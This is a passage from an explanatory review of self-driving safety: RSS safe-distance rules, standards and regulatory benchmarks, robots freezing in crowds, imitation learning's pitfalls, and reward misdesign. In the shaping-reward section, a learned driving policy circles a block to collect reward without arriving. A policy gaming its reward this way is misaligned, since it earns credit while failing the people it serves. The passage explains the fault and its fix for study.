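The required reaction, called the proper response, depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car is following another, they are already in line, so the lengthwise distance became unsafe last and the rear car must brake. If they are side by side, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and both must stop moving towards each other. A driver who swerves into a gap that is too short has therefore broken the rules, even though the car behind runs into theirs.

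Under the proper response, a following car may drive normally, within the acceleration limit, during the response time. It must then brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped.

The proof is by induction. It shows that each safe moment leads to another with no crash in between. A car starts moving only when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, the cars cannot crash, because the gap must become too short before they collide. If the gap does become too short, the car begins its proper response at that moment, with just enough room to stop even if the front car brakes at its assumed maximum. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops and waits until it does, and the same argument then applies from that point.

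The argument treats each pair of road users separately. In traffic, the car calculates how much each neighbour restricts its acceleration and applies the strictest limit. This is quick to compute, but it works only because the definitions avoid contradictory requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car in front might have to accelerate and brake at once.

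*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS expresses its rules through equations of motion and never formalises them in logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. It proposes a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of the objection with a computer-checked proof, produced with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the lengthwise part of RSS is collision-free and optimal.

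### When other drivers break the rules

If every road user followed RSS, there would be no collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow it at all times, but finds RSS useful for deciding who was responsible for an accident.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for bad driving through the fifth rule. Suppose another car keeps drifting into the self-driving car's lane when it should have stopped. The self-driving car predicts where the other car will go if it continues, and must brake or swerve if doing so would prevent a crash, but it must not break its obligations to anyone else. If the only escape would endanger a third car, RSS doesn't require it, and the self-driving car may be hit when it could have avoided the crash. nuTonomy's test raised a similar problem, because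 ranking the car's own fault first led to a faster impact.

Two cars can also collide without either being responsible under RSS. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. To be safe against this, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 metres behind every car it follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because drivers commonly keep much shorter distances. They instead let the car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that assumption is wrong, the car may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule, while the driver who broke one avoids the crash.

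### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee assumes limits on what other road users do. If the front car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, for instance because it has hit a lorry, the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this but reject an enormous value because the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads, in which case the car would have to know which kind of road it is on.

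The guarantee also depends on the car detecting other road users. The formula takes positions and speeds as given, so it cannot set a safe distance from a vehicle that the sensors miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent systems able to detect any object. They also limit how far a car must allow for hidden people. For example, a car passing a parked van may assume that nobody behind the van will run out faster than a set speed.

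The guarantee does not cover most traffic law. A car can illegally pass a stopped school bus while keeping every distance that RSS requires. If RSS serves as a safety filter, a separate layer that checks the planner's proposals, it would let that plan through.

### Who sets the numbers?

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. A drafting-stage overview (IEEE, 2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It lists the assumptions a safety model must include for each of several common situations. For a car driving between two others, for example, the model must include limits on how hard the car ahead brakes, how quickly the car behind responds, and how hard the car behind accelerates and brakes. The RSS formula uses almost the same quantities.

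The overview gives the limits as symbols, without values, and the values in the research it cites vary widely. For pedestrians, that research includes an average speed of 1.5 metres per second at a crossing and a maximum of 12.4 metres per second when running. A planner that assumed the maximum would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

IEEE has since added two documents, according to its *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, is a guide to applying the standard and covers ways to find suitable values for the limits. An amendment in May 2026 added more situations and types of road user. But according to IEEE's working-group page, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and complying with it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. Eight companies vote in the group, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, so the industry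 has a large part in deciding what a car must be ready for. US regulators sometimes attend as observers.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. The original text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, sets the following distance by multiplying speed by a time gap, which gives 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. At that speed, the RSS formula gives about 33 metres with the first set of numbers above and about 19 with the higher braking figure. IEEE notes that the regulation counts braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so a car that relied on 6 m/s² to justify a shorter gap would be planning on an emergency manoeuvre whenever the gap became unsafe. IEEE's overview also cites a German rule that lets a car assume the vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s².

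For some dangerous situations, Regulation 157 uses a simulated driver as a benchmark. If a "competent and careful" driver could have prevented the crash, the automated system should prevent it too. The regulation offers two mathematical models of such a driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. In each near-crash, a slower car had suddenly moved into the driver's lane. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording and let each model take over.

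The first model detects the other car once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. After another 1.15 seconds the model can brake, but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second model reacts in proportion to the threat and generally braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison favours the human drivers, because near-crashes are by definition cases in which the driver avoided a crash. Even so, if regulators used the first model, they could excuse an automated system for crashes that ordinary drivers avoided.

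The competent-driver benchmark now applies more widely. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185. They require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 for Regulation 157, under which an active system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions". Under both texts, someone must still decide what a competent driver would foresee.

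### The freezing robot problem

A car can also be too cautious to make progress. Suppose a car 5 metres long wants to merge between two others, all travelling at 20 metres per second. With the first set of numbers, it needs 43.2 metres in front and the same behind, which makes a gap of about 91 metres. With the higher braking figure, it needs about 53 metres. If drivers in that lane leave 30 metres between cars, it will wait until someone makes room.

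*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this fault in robots that move through crowds. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem and considered it a fault because a workable path usually exists.

Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, reproduce an argument that uncertainty about where people will go can't be the only reason robots freeze in crowds, so better prediction alone may not solve the problem. An uncertain robot freezes because it has to keep clear of everywhere people might be, which leaves no free space. But a planner that knows exactly where each person will walk also freezes in a dense crowd if it treats those paths as fixed, because the gaps between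 them may be narrower than the robot. People get through by making room for each other, which this planner doesn't take into account.

The proposed solution is to predict the robot's path $f^{(R)}$ and everyone else's paths $f$ together, given the observations $z$ so far:

$$p(f^{(R)}, f \mid z)$$

The robot plans its path as one more member of the crowd, on the assumption that people will give way a little as it gives way to them. On this argument, the robot should not take the shortcut of predicting how people will react to whatever path it chooses, because it would then act as if it controlled the crowd and become aggressive and possibly dangerous.

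Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in 488 runs among real people, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 for the best cooperative planner. Human operators steering the robot remotely did better than any planner. In the densest crowds, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, every planner consistently failed. The percentages are weak evidence about cars because these were slow robots among pedestrians. However, the reason for freezing also applies to a car waiting to merge.

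Both learned planners and those that follow hand-written rules can freeze. In a later simulation study that Trautman and Patel also reproduce, one planner trained by reinforcement learning froze, and another kept moving but collided too often to be usable.

### Learning the limits from traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made agile driving one of their three goals for RSS because an overly cautious car, such as one that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust, confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. RSS instead lets the car count on the driver behind to brake within the assumed limits. The group's later *Vision Zero* (2019) repeats the goal and shows that the guarantees also hold for other patterns of braking. The 91-metre gap still stays the same unless someone changes the numbers used to calculate it.

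Some researchers therefore take the numbers from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system for predicting vehicles' movements that infers limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement from their recent paths, partly to reduce excessive caution. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, instead learn how drivers share responsibility for avoiding each other. Their method limits how quickly a car may use up its safety margin and divides the duty to preserve that margin between road users according to the situation. A car can then rely on others to do their usual share instead of assuming they will behave in the worst possible way.

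The formula is meant to protect against emergency braking, but recorded traffic contains very little of it. Suppose no driver in the recordings brakes harder than 5 m/s², and engineers use that as the front car's maximum. The first safe gap shrinks from 43.2 metres to 28.2, which makes merging easier. But if a driver ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the worst case is an impact at 11 metres per second, or about 39 km/h.

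## What do planners learn from human drivers?

Recorded driving can supply more than the numbers in a safe-distance formula. Imitation learning copies the driving itself, so nobody has to write down what good driving is. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, takes pairs of a situation $s$ and the driver's action $a$ from a set of recordings $D$. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

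$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

### Why small mistakes grow

Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of getting back to it. A policy that drifts half a metre towards the kerb is in a situation it has hardly seen. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the drift gets worse. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this compounding of errors, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a formula for how bad it can get. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, the drive has $H$ steps, and each step that goes badly costs one point. The expected loss is then at most about

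$$\min(H,\ \epsilon H^2)$$

The limit grows with $H^2$ because the planner has $H$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With one error in 10,000 decisions and ten decisions a second, the limit is 1% of a ten-second drive, 10% of a 100-second drive, and all of a 17-minute drive.

The 2010 paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the policy drive, asks an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that even DAgger can't improve on the squared growth in the worst case. But the proof uses a specially constructed problem, and on an ordinary road a car that has drifted can usually steer back if its policy has learned how.

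### Inferring costs from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function that would explain the choices drivers made. A planner can apply that function to roads where no driving was recorded. But many cost functions explain the same choices. For example, if every route has zero cost, every route is optimal, including the ones the drivers chose.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity with probabilities. They describe each path by its features, such as its length and number of left turns. Of all the probability distributions that match the drivers' average features, they choose the one that expresses no other preference. In this distribution, a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost $C$:

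$$P(\text{path})=\frac{e^{-C(\text{path})}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}} e^{-C}}$$

Suppose drivers can take a 10-minute route with two left turns or a 12-minute route with none. Start with a cost of 0.5 per minute and nothing for turns. The routes then cost 5 and 6, and the model gives the shorter one a probability of

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-6}}\approx 0.73$$

In the recordings, however, only 27% of drivers take the route with two left turns. The model predicts an average of 1.46 left turns per trip, while the drivers make 0.54. If the cost of time stays fixed, training therefore raises the cost of a left turn. When a left turn costs 1, as much as two minutes of travel, this route costs 7 and the other costs 6. The probability of taking it then falls to 0.27, which matches the drivers.

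Only the difference between the two totals matters, so a penalty of 0.5 per turn and none for time would fit these drivers equally well. Trips with other combinations of minutes and turns are needed to tell the two sets of penalties apart. Ziebart and colleagues used data from 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and their learned penalties predicted routes better than travel time alone.

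### Scoring trajectories with a neural network

The features of a good trajectory through traffic are hard to list. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 planner from Uber that uses a neural network to compute costs from lidar data and a detailed map. The network assigns a cost to every spot on the ground around the car for each moment in the next three seconds. The planner generates many trajectories that the car could physically drive, adds up the costs of the spots each one passes through, and picks the one with the lowest total.

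Nobody can label the correct cost of a patch of road, so the training compares trajectories. It treats the human driver's trajectory as the good example and random alternatives as bad ones. For alternative $i$, the loss is

$$\sum_t\big[\hat c^{\,t}-c_i^{\,t}+d_i^{\,t}+\gamma_i^{\,t}\big]_+$$

Here $\hat c^{\,t}$ is the cost of the human's position at time $t$, $c_i^{\,t}$ is the cost of the alternative's position, and $d_i^{\,t}$ is the distance between them. The term $\gamma_i^{\,t}$ is a fixed penalty if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits another vehicle at time $t$, and zero otherwise. If an alternative is 3 metres away and runs a red light, and the penalty is 10, the loss reaches zero only when the cost of the human's position is at least 13 lower than the cost of the alternative's.

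Zeng and colleagues compared planned trajectories with the recorded movements of other vehicles. Within three seconds, 0.78% of their planner's trajectories hit another vehicle, compared with 1.72% for plain imitation and 2.21% for a simple hand-written cost map. Without the penalty $\gamma$, a rule written by engineers, their planner's collision rate rose to 1.40%, so much of its improvement over imitation came from that rule. Plain imitation stayed closer to the human's path, with an average error of 1.9 metres after three seconds, compared with 2.4 metres for their planner.

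*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) brought the exponential formula to this kind of network. The formula turns a learned cost map into probabilities over 1,000 template trajectories, and training adjusts the map to make the expert's trajectory likely.

*SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, scores a much larger set. It groups recorded human driving into 1,024 typical paths and 256 typical speed profiles, which combine into 262,144 trajectories. The network first scores paths and speed profiles separately, keeps the best 20 of each, and then scores the 400 combinations in detail. In training, a candidate's target probability falls exponentially with its squared distance from the human's trajectory. A rule-based teacher also grades the 400 combinations on safety, progress, comfort and compliance with rules, and the network learns to predict those grades.

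The planner completed 70% of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, while the best earlier system in the comparison completed 69%. It also scored 92.0 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark. However, the planner combines its predicted grades using NAVSIM's weights, so this score partly measures how well the network has learned the benchmark's formula.

### False cues

A policy can predict human actions accurately while relying on the wrong cues. In the main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a driver brakes for a pedestrian and a dashboard light comes on. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This works on the recordings because the light is on whenever the driver brakes. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. If the dashboard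 is hidden, the network has to use the pedestrian as its cue.

The car's own past movement can mislead a policy in the same way. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in a realistic video game, in which one policy received the car's recent path and another did not. The policy that received the path predicted held-out human driving better. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other policy did and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4 on average.

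*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a policy that repeats its previous action a copycat. In the related inertia problem, the policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each variant has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one variant works on another.

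### ChauffeurNet: penalties added to imitation

Waymo met these problems in a system that drove a real car. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The network took in a simplified view from above, showing the road, the route, traffic lights and boxes for other road users, and produced a trajectory. Pure imitation was not enough, even with 30 million examples. On a narrow street with a parked car, the policy got stuck or hit the car instead of steering around it.

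Bansal and colleagues made three main changes:

- They shifted the car's recorded position by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. The network could then learn to recover from a drift.
- They added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. The expert recordings contained no collisions, so a collision penalty alone would have had little effect once the network had learned to stay near the expert's path. Some of the shifted paths did hit things, which gave the penalty something to correct.
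- For a random half of the examples, they turned off the reward for imitation and trained only on the other terms, including these penalties.

ChauffeurNet was trained with the car's past movement hidden in half of the examples. Otherwise the network could have learned to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and it would never have stopped when driving by itself.

In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, the final version collided in 10%, while versions that lacked one or more of the changes collided about half the time. In another 20 tests, the car started off-centre as it approached a bend. Pure imitation never recovered, while the final version always did. The final version was worse than one of the simpler versions at following a slow vehicle, because it sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. It also drove a real car through turns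 and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues considered it "not yet fully competitive" with conventional planners.

The final version predicted the expert's recorded positions less accurately than pure imitation did, but it drove much better. Accuracy on recordings is therefore a poor measure of driving ability, as in the video-game experiment.

### "Imitation Is Not Enough": a simple safety reward

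ChauffeurNet learned from fixed examples and never experienced the results of its own driving during training. Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper from Waymo and Google researchers, let the policy drive in simulation and combined imitation with reinforcement learning (trial and error under a reward):

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta^t R_t\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

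In the first part, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\delta$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second part is behaviour cloning, weighted by $\lambda$. Both parts guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but elsewhere it relies mainly on the reward.

The reward has only two terms. If $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle and $e$ is how far the car is inside the edge of the road,

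$$R=\min(d-1,\,0)+\max\big(\min(e-1,\,0),\,-2\big)$$

A car that is 0.4 metres from another vehicle and well inside the road gets a reward of −0.6, and one with at least a metre to spare on all sides gets zero. The reward does not cover progress, comfort or traffic law, which the policy has to learn from human driving.

Lu and colleagues took their data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and rated each scene by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in it. The following policies all trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. A failure is a ten-second scene in which the vehicle collides with something or leaves the road.

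| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method in the hardest scenes. Across all scenes it had no advantage over that method, and it made less progress. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making safety much worse, but a large one led to more failures.

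The simulation also limits the evidence, because other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react. They sometimes drove into the policy's vehicle after it had slowed down or taken another path. These collisions accounted for 15 of the 40 failures of the combined policy that Lu and colleagues examined. In another seven, the vehicle moved into another lane and collided there, which happened in none of the 40 failures they examined for the better imitation method. The researchers attribute a few failures to the lack of a reward for obeying traffic rules.

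### What has replaced them

Few researchers now expect imitation alone to produce a complete driving policy. Xu and colleagues call imitation a "policy bootstrapper" that gives the policy a good idea of normal driving, after which reinforcement learning can refine it. Systems that score many candidate trajectories, such as SparseDriveV2, are now a common alternative to networks that output only one.

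ChauffeurNet's technique of altering recorded trajectories is still in use, but now mainly to train the scorer. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shifts recorded trajectories towards the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead, because planners mostly propose safe options and a scorer trained on their proposals gets few borderline examples. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recording shows only one of the reasonable trajectories for a scene. Its method alters the recorded trajectory to produce alternatives, grades each in simulation, and trains the planner on the good ones and the scorer on all of them. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains a planner by reinforcement learning without any human demonstrations.

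### Sensible exceptions or bad habits?

One argument for copying human drivers is that they know when to bend a rule. Recordings could teach a planner roughly how long drivers wait behind a stopped van before they cross the solid line. Like Gerdes and Thornton, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues argue in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) that small departures from the rules keep traffic flowing. Hand-written rules also miss much of how people drive. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a rule-based selector picked the candidate trajectory closest to the expert's in 0.32% of cases, while a learned selector did so in 12%.

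The argument against learning from recordings of human drivers is that they also show drivers breaking the law, and several groups have measured how often. Bogdoll and colleagues examined Waymo's public driving data, leaving out vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the speed limit. Drivers kept strictly to the limit in just over 60% of cases, and very few exceeded it by more than a third. Only a little over half always kept a three-second gap, which is recommended in the US but not required by law.

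*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) found much lower rates in four other datasets. Between 1% and 6% of road users exceeded 50 km/h, which the study used as a general urban limit instead of the posted one. Fewer than 2% crossed a solid line. Some of these violations are measurement errors, since one dataset contains speeds of almost 100 metres per second. *SinD 2.0* (2026) reports far higher rates at some Chinese intersections. One site in Chongqing had a red-light running rate of 18% for motor vehicles, and at another, 53% crossed a solid line before the junction.

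These figures describe traffic in general. A company that copies only its own trained drivers, as Waymo did for ChauffeurNet, should have fewer violations in its data. None of these studies measured incomplete stops, though rolling stops are a familiar human habit. (Tesla's cars made them too, but as a deliberate feature.)

A planner doesn't necessarily break rules as often as the drivers it learned from. If 18% of drivers run a red light and the rest stop, Ziebart and colleagues' formula gives running it a cost 1.5 higher than stopping, so a planner that always picks the lowest cost will stop every time. If 53% cross a solid line, crossing has a slightly lower cost than not crossing, and the same planner will always cross. Because this planner does what most drivers do in each situation, it can still reproduce a habit that is rare overall in situations where most drivers share it, such as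 the first second after a light turns red.

Learned drivers also break rules for reasons other than copying humans. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that, in simulation, one system committed up to 2.9 traffic-light violations per kilometre and another at most 0.2. In most cases the light had been red for a while, so the violations look more like failures to respond to the light than a copied habit of driving through as it changes.

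Penalties for breaking rules don't automatically stop a planner from copying drivers' habits. In Zeng and colleagues' formula, the penalty applies only to the alternatives, so if the recorded driver crossed a solid line, training still treats that trajectory as the best one. In SparseDriveV2, the rule-based teacher can give such a trajectory a low score while the imitation term favours it, and the outcome depends on their weights. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering undesirable behaviour out of the data, but a filter that removes every solid-line crossing also removes sensible ones, such as passing a broken-down van.

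Planners can learn from recordings when drivers depart from a rule and how they do it safely, but not whether the drivers had a good reason. Someone still has to specify which reasons count, such as an obstruction and a clear view ahead, before software can separate justified exceptions from habits. Bogdoll and colleagues cite a method that grades demonstrations against rules written in signal temporal logic and learns mainly from those that score well, but its developers had tested it only in small experiments of their own design.

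## How do reward functions for driving go wrong?

A planner that learns by trial and error doesn't pick up human drivers' habits, but someone has to write the reward it learns from. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues worked out the full reward for ten of these papers, usually by writing to the researchers, then applied eight checks and found faults in nearly every reward.

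| Check | What it looks for | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19, and 2 arguable cases |
| 2. Preference order | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A better score for driving than for parking, at a crash rate people would reject | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more reward | One mild case |
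| 5. Missing attributes | Results that matter but don't affect the reward | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The same result counted twice | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusting the reward until the policy drives well | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, time step, discounting or end of a drive | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is only a warning. For example, a reward for progress that ignores comfort can produce a jerky ride. A collision penalty and a separate charge for repairs count damage to the car twice. Designing a reward by trial and error is risky because researchers adjust it to suit one learning algorithm and a short training run, and nobody knows what behaviour it will produce in other conditions.

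For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could test scored the crash higher. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. Another came with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. This reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and took off 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimated a score of 501 for the car that crashes and 0 for the parked one.

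### What crash rate would a reward accept?

The two remaining rewards did score the parked car higher. Knox and colleagues asked how often a car would have to crash before these rewards favoured staying parked. Let $q$ be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected score $G$ when

$$G_{\text{parked}}=q\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

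This value of $q$ is the indifference point. One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, was for crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a left turn of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds:

- A successful turn lasts 20 steps and scores −0.2 + 1 = 0.8.
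- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- A parked car loses points for 100 steps and scores −1.

The indifference point is therefore

$$q=\frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)}\approx 0.835$$

That is about five successful turns for each crash, or one crash every 0.11 km. The other reward, for driving through crowds, was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues calculated that this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They had estimated the drunk driver's rate by multiplying the usual rate for that age by 37. These ratios imply the following distances:

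| Driver or reward | Distance per crash |
|---|---|
| Junction reward | 0.11 km |
| Crowd reward | 1.02 km |
| Drunk driver aged 16 or 17 | about 2,000 km |
| Typical driver aged 16 or 17 | about 75,000 km |

To match even the drunk teenage driver, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a left turn across traffic is more dangerous per kilometre than most driving, and a policy may crash far less often than its reward would allow. But neither point is enough to explain such a large gap.

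Researchers keep the penalty for crashing small because an untrained policy crashes constantly, and with a large penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Shaping rewards and the car that drives in circles

If a car earns a reward only when it arrives, an untrained policy may never earn one and so have nothing to learn from. Many researchers therefore add shaping rewards, extra points for behaviour that usually leads to a good result. In the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, cars were rewarded for overtaking and penalised for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or leaving the middle of the lane. Each of these can discourage good driving in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies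 when the car moves over to give a pedestrian more room. The racing-game researchers reported that their reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track, so it didn't take the best line.

A worse fault occurs when a car earns points for approaching its destination but loses none for moving away. Suppose the destination is 100 metres away, arriving is worth 100 points, and each metre closer is worth 1. Driving straight there earns 200 points. But a car that circles a block, getting 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, earns 20 points per lap. After 11 laps it has 220 points and is no closer than when it started, so a policy that maximises its reward will keep circling for as long as the drive lasts.

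The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the car earned for approaching. Knox and colleagues refer readers to a general version that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. It gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which here could be minus the distance to the destination. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\delta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

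where $\delta$ is the discount factor for later rewards. With $\delta=1$, a lap of the block earns 20 − 20 = 0. Over a whole drive of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\delta^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the car does. If the final term is zero, every policy gets the same total from shaping, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

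This guarantee has conditions. In the basic version, the potential can depend only on the situation, not on what the car did to get there. The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the rest of the problem. The potential must also be zero at every ending, including crashes and time limits. Otherwise, a car that crashes 40 metres short of the destination keeps 60 points of shaping reward, while a parked car gets none. (For a drive that never ends, it is enough that $\delta$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.)

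Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee. Even a correct shaping reward doesn't fix a flaw in the main reward. Suppose the main reward is the share of the route that the car completes. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues would rather use the second.

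### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

Raising the collision penalty creates a statistical problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua described it in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), a year before they published RSS. In their example, a car learning to overtake scores between −1 and 1 on each attempt, unless the attempt ends in an accident, which scores $-r$. If accidents have probability $p$, they lower the average score by $pr$.

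Suppose a reckless policy completes ten more overtakes per hundred attempts than a cautious one, and each overtake is worth 2 points more than staying behind. The reckless policy then gains an extra 0.2 points per attempt on average, before counting accidents. If it also causes one extra accident in 10,000 attempts, the accident penalty must exceed 2,000 points for the cautious policy to score higher. If it causes one extra accident in a billion attempts, the penalty must exceed 200 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that to keep the accident probability down to $p$, designers need a penalty much larger than $1/p$.

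Such a penalty makes the scores extremely uneven. The variance of an attempt's total score $R$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\;\ge\;pr^2-(pr+1-p)^2\;\approx\;pr^2$$

If the penalty $r$ is $1/p$, the variance of the score is about $1/p$, and a larger penalty increases it. With $p$ at one in a billion, almost every attempt scores between −1 and 1. On average, one attempt in a billion ends in an accident and scores minus a billion, so the car has very few accidents to learn from. Estimating the average score to within about 0.1 would take around 100 billion attempts. A standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline from each score, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

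Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore take safety out of the learning problem. Their policy learns only what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner with no learned components turns these into a cost function and finds the lowest-cost trajectory within hard limits. For example, when giving way, the car should reach the crossing point of the two paths at least half a second after the other vehicle, and the cost rises with any shortfall. The hard limits keep the car on the road and away from the predicted positions of other vehicles.

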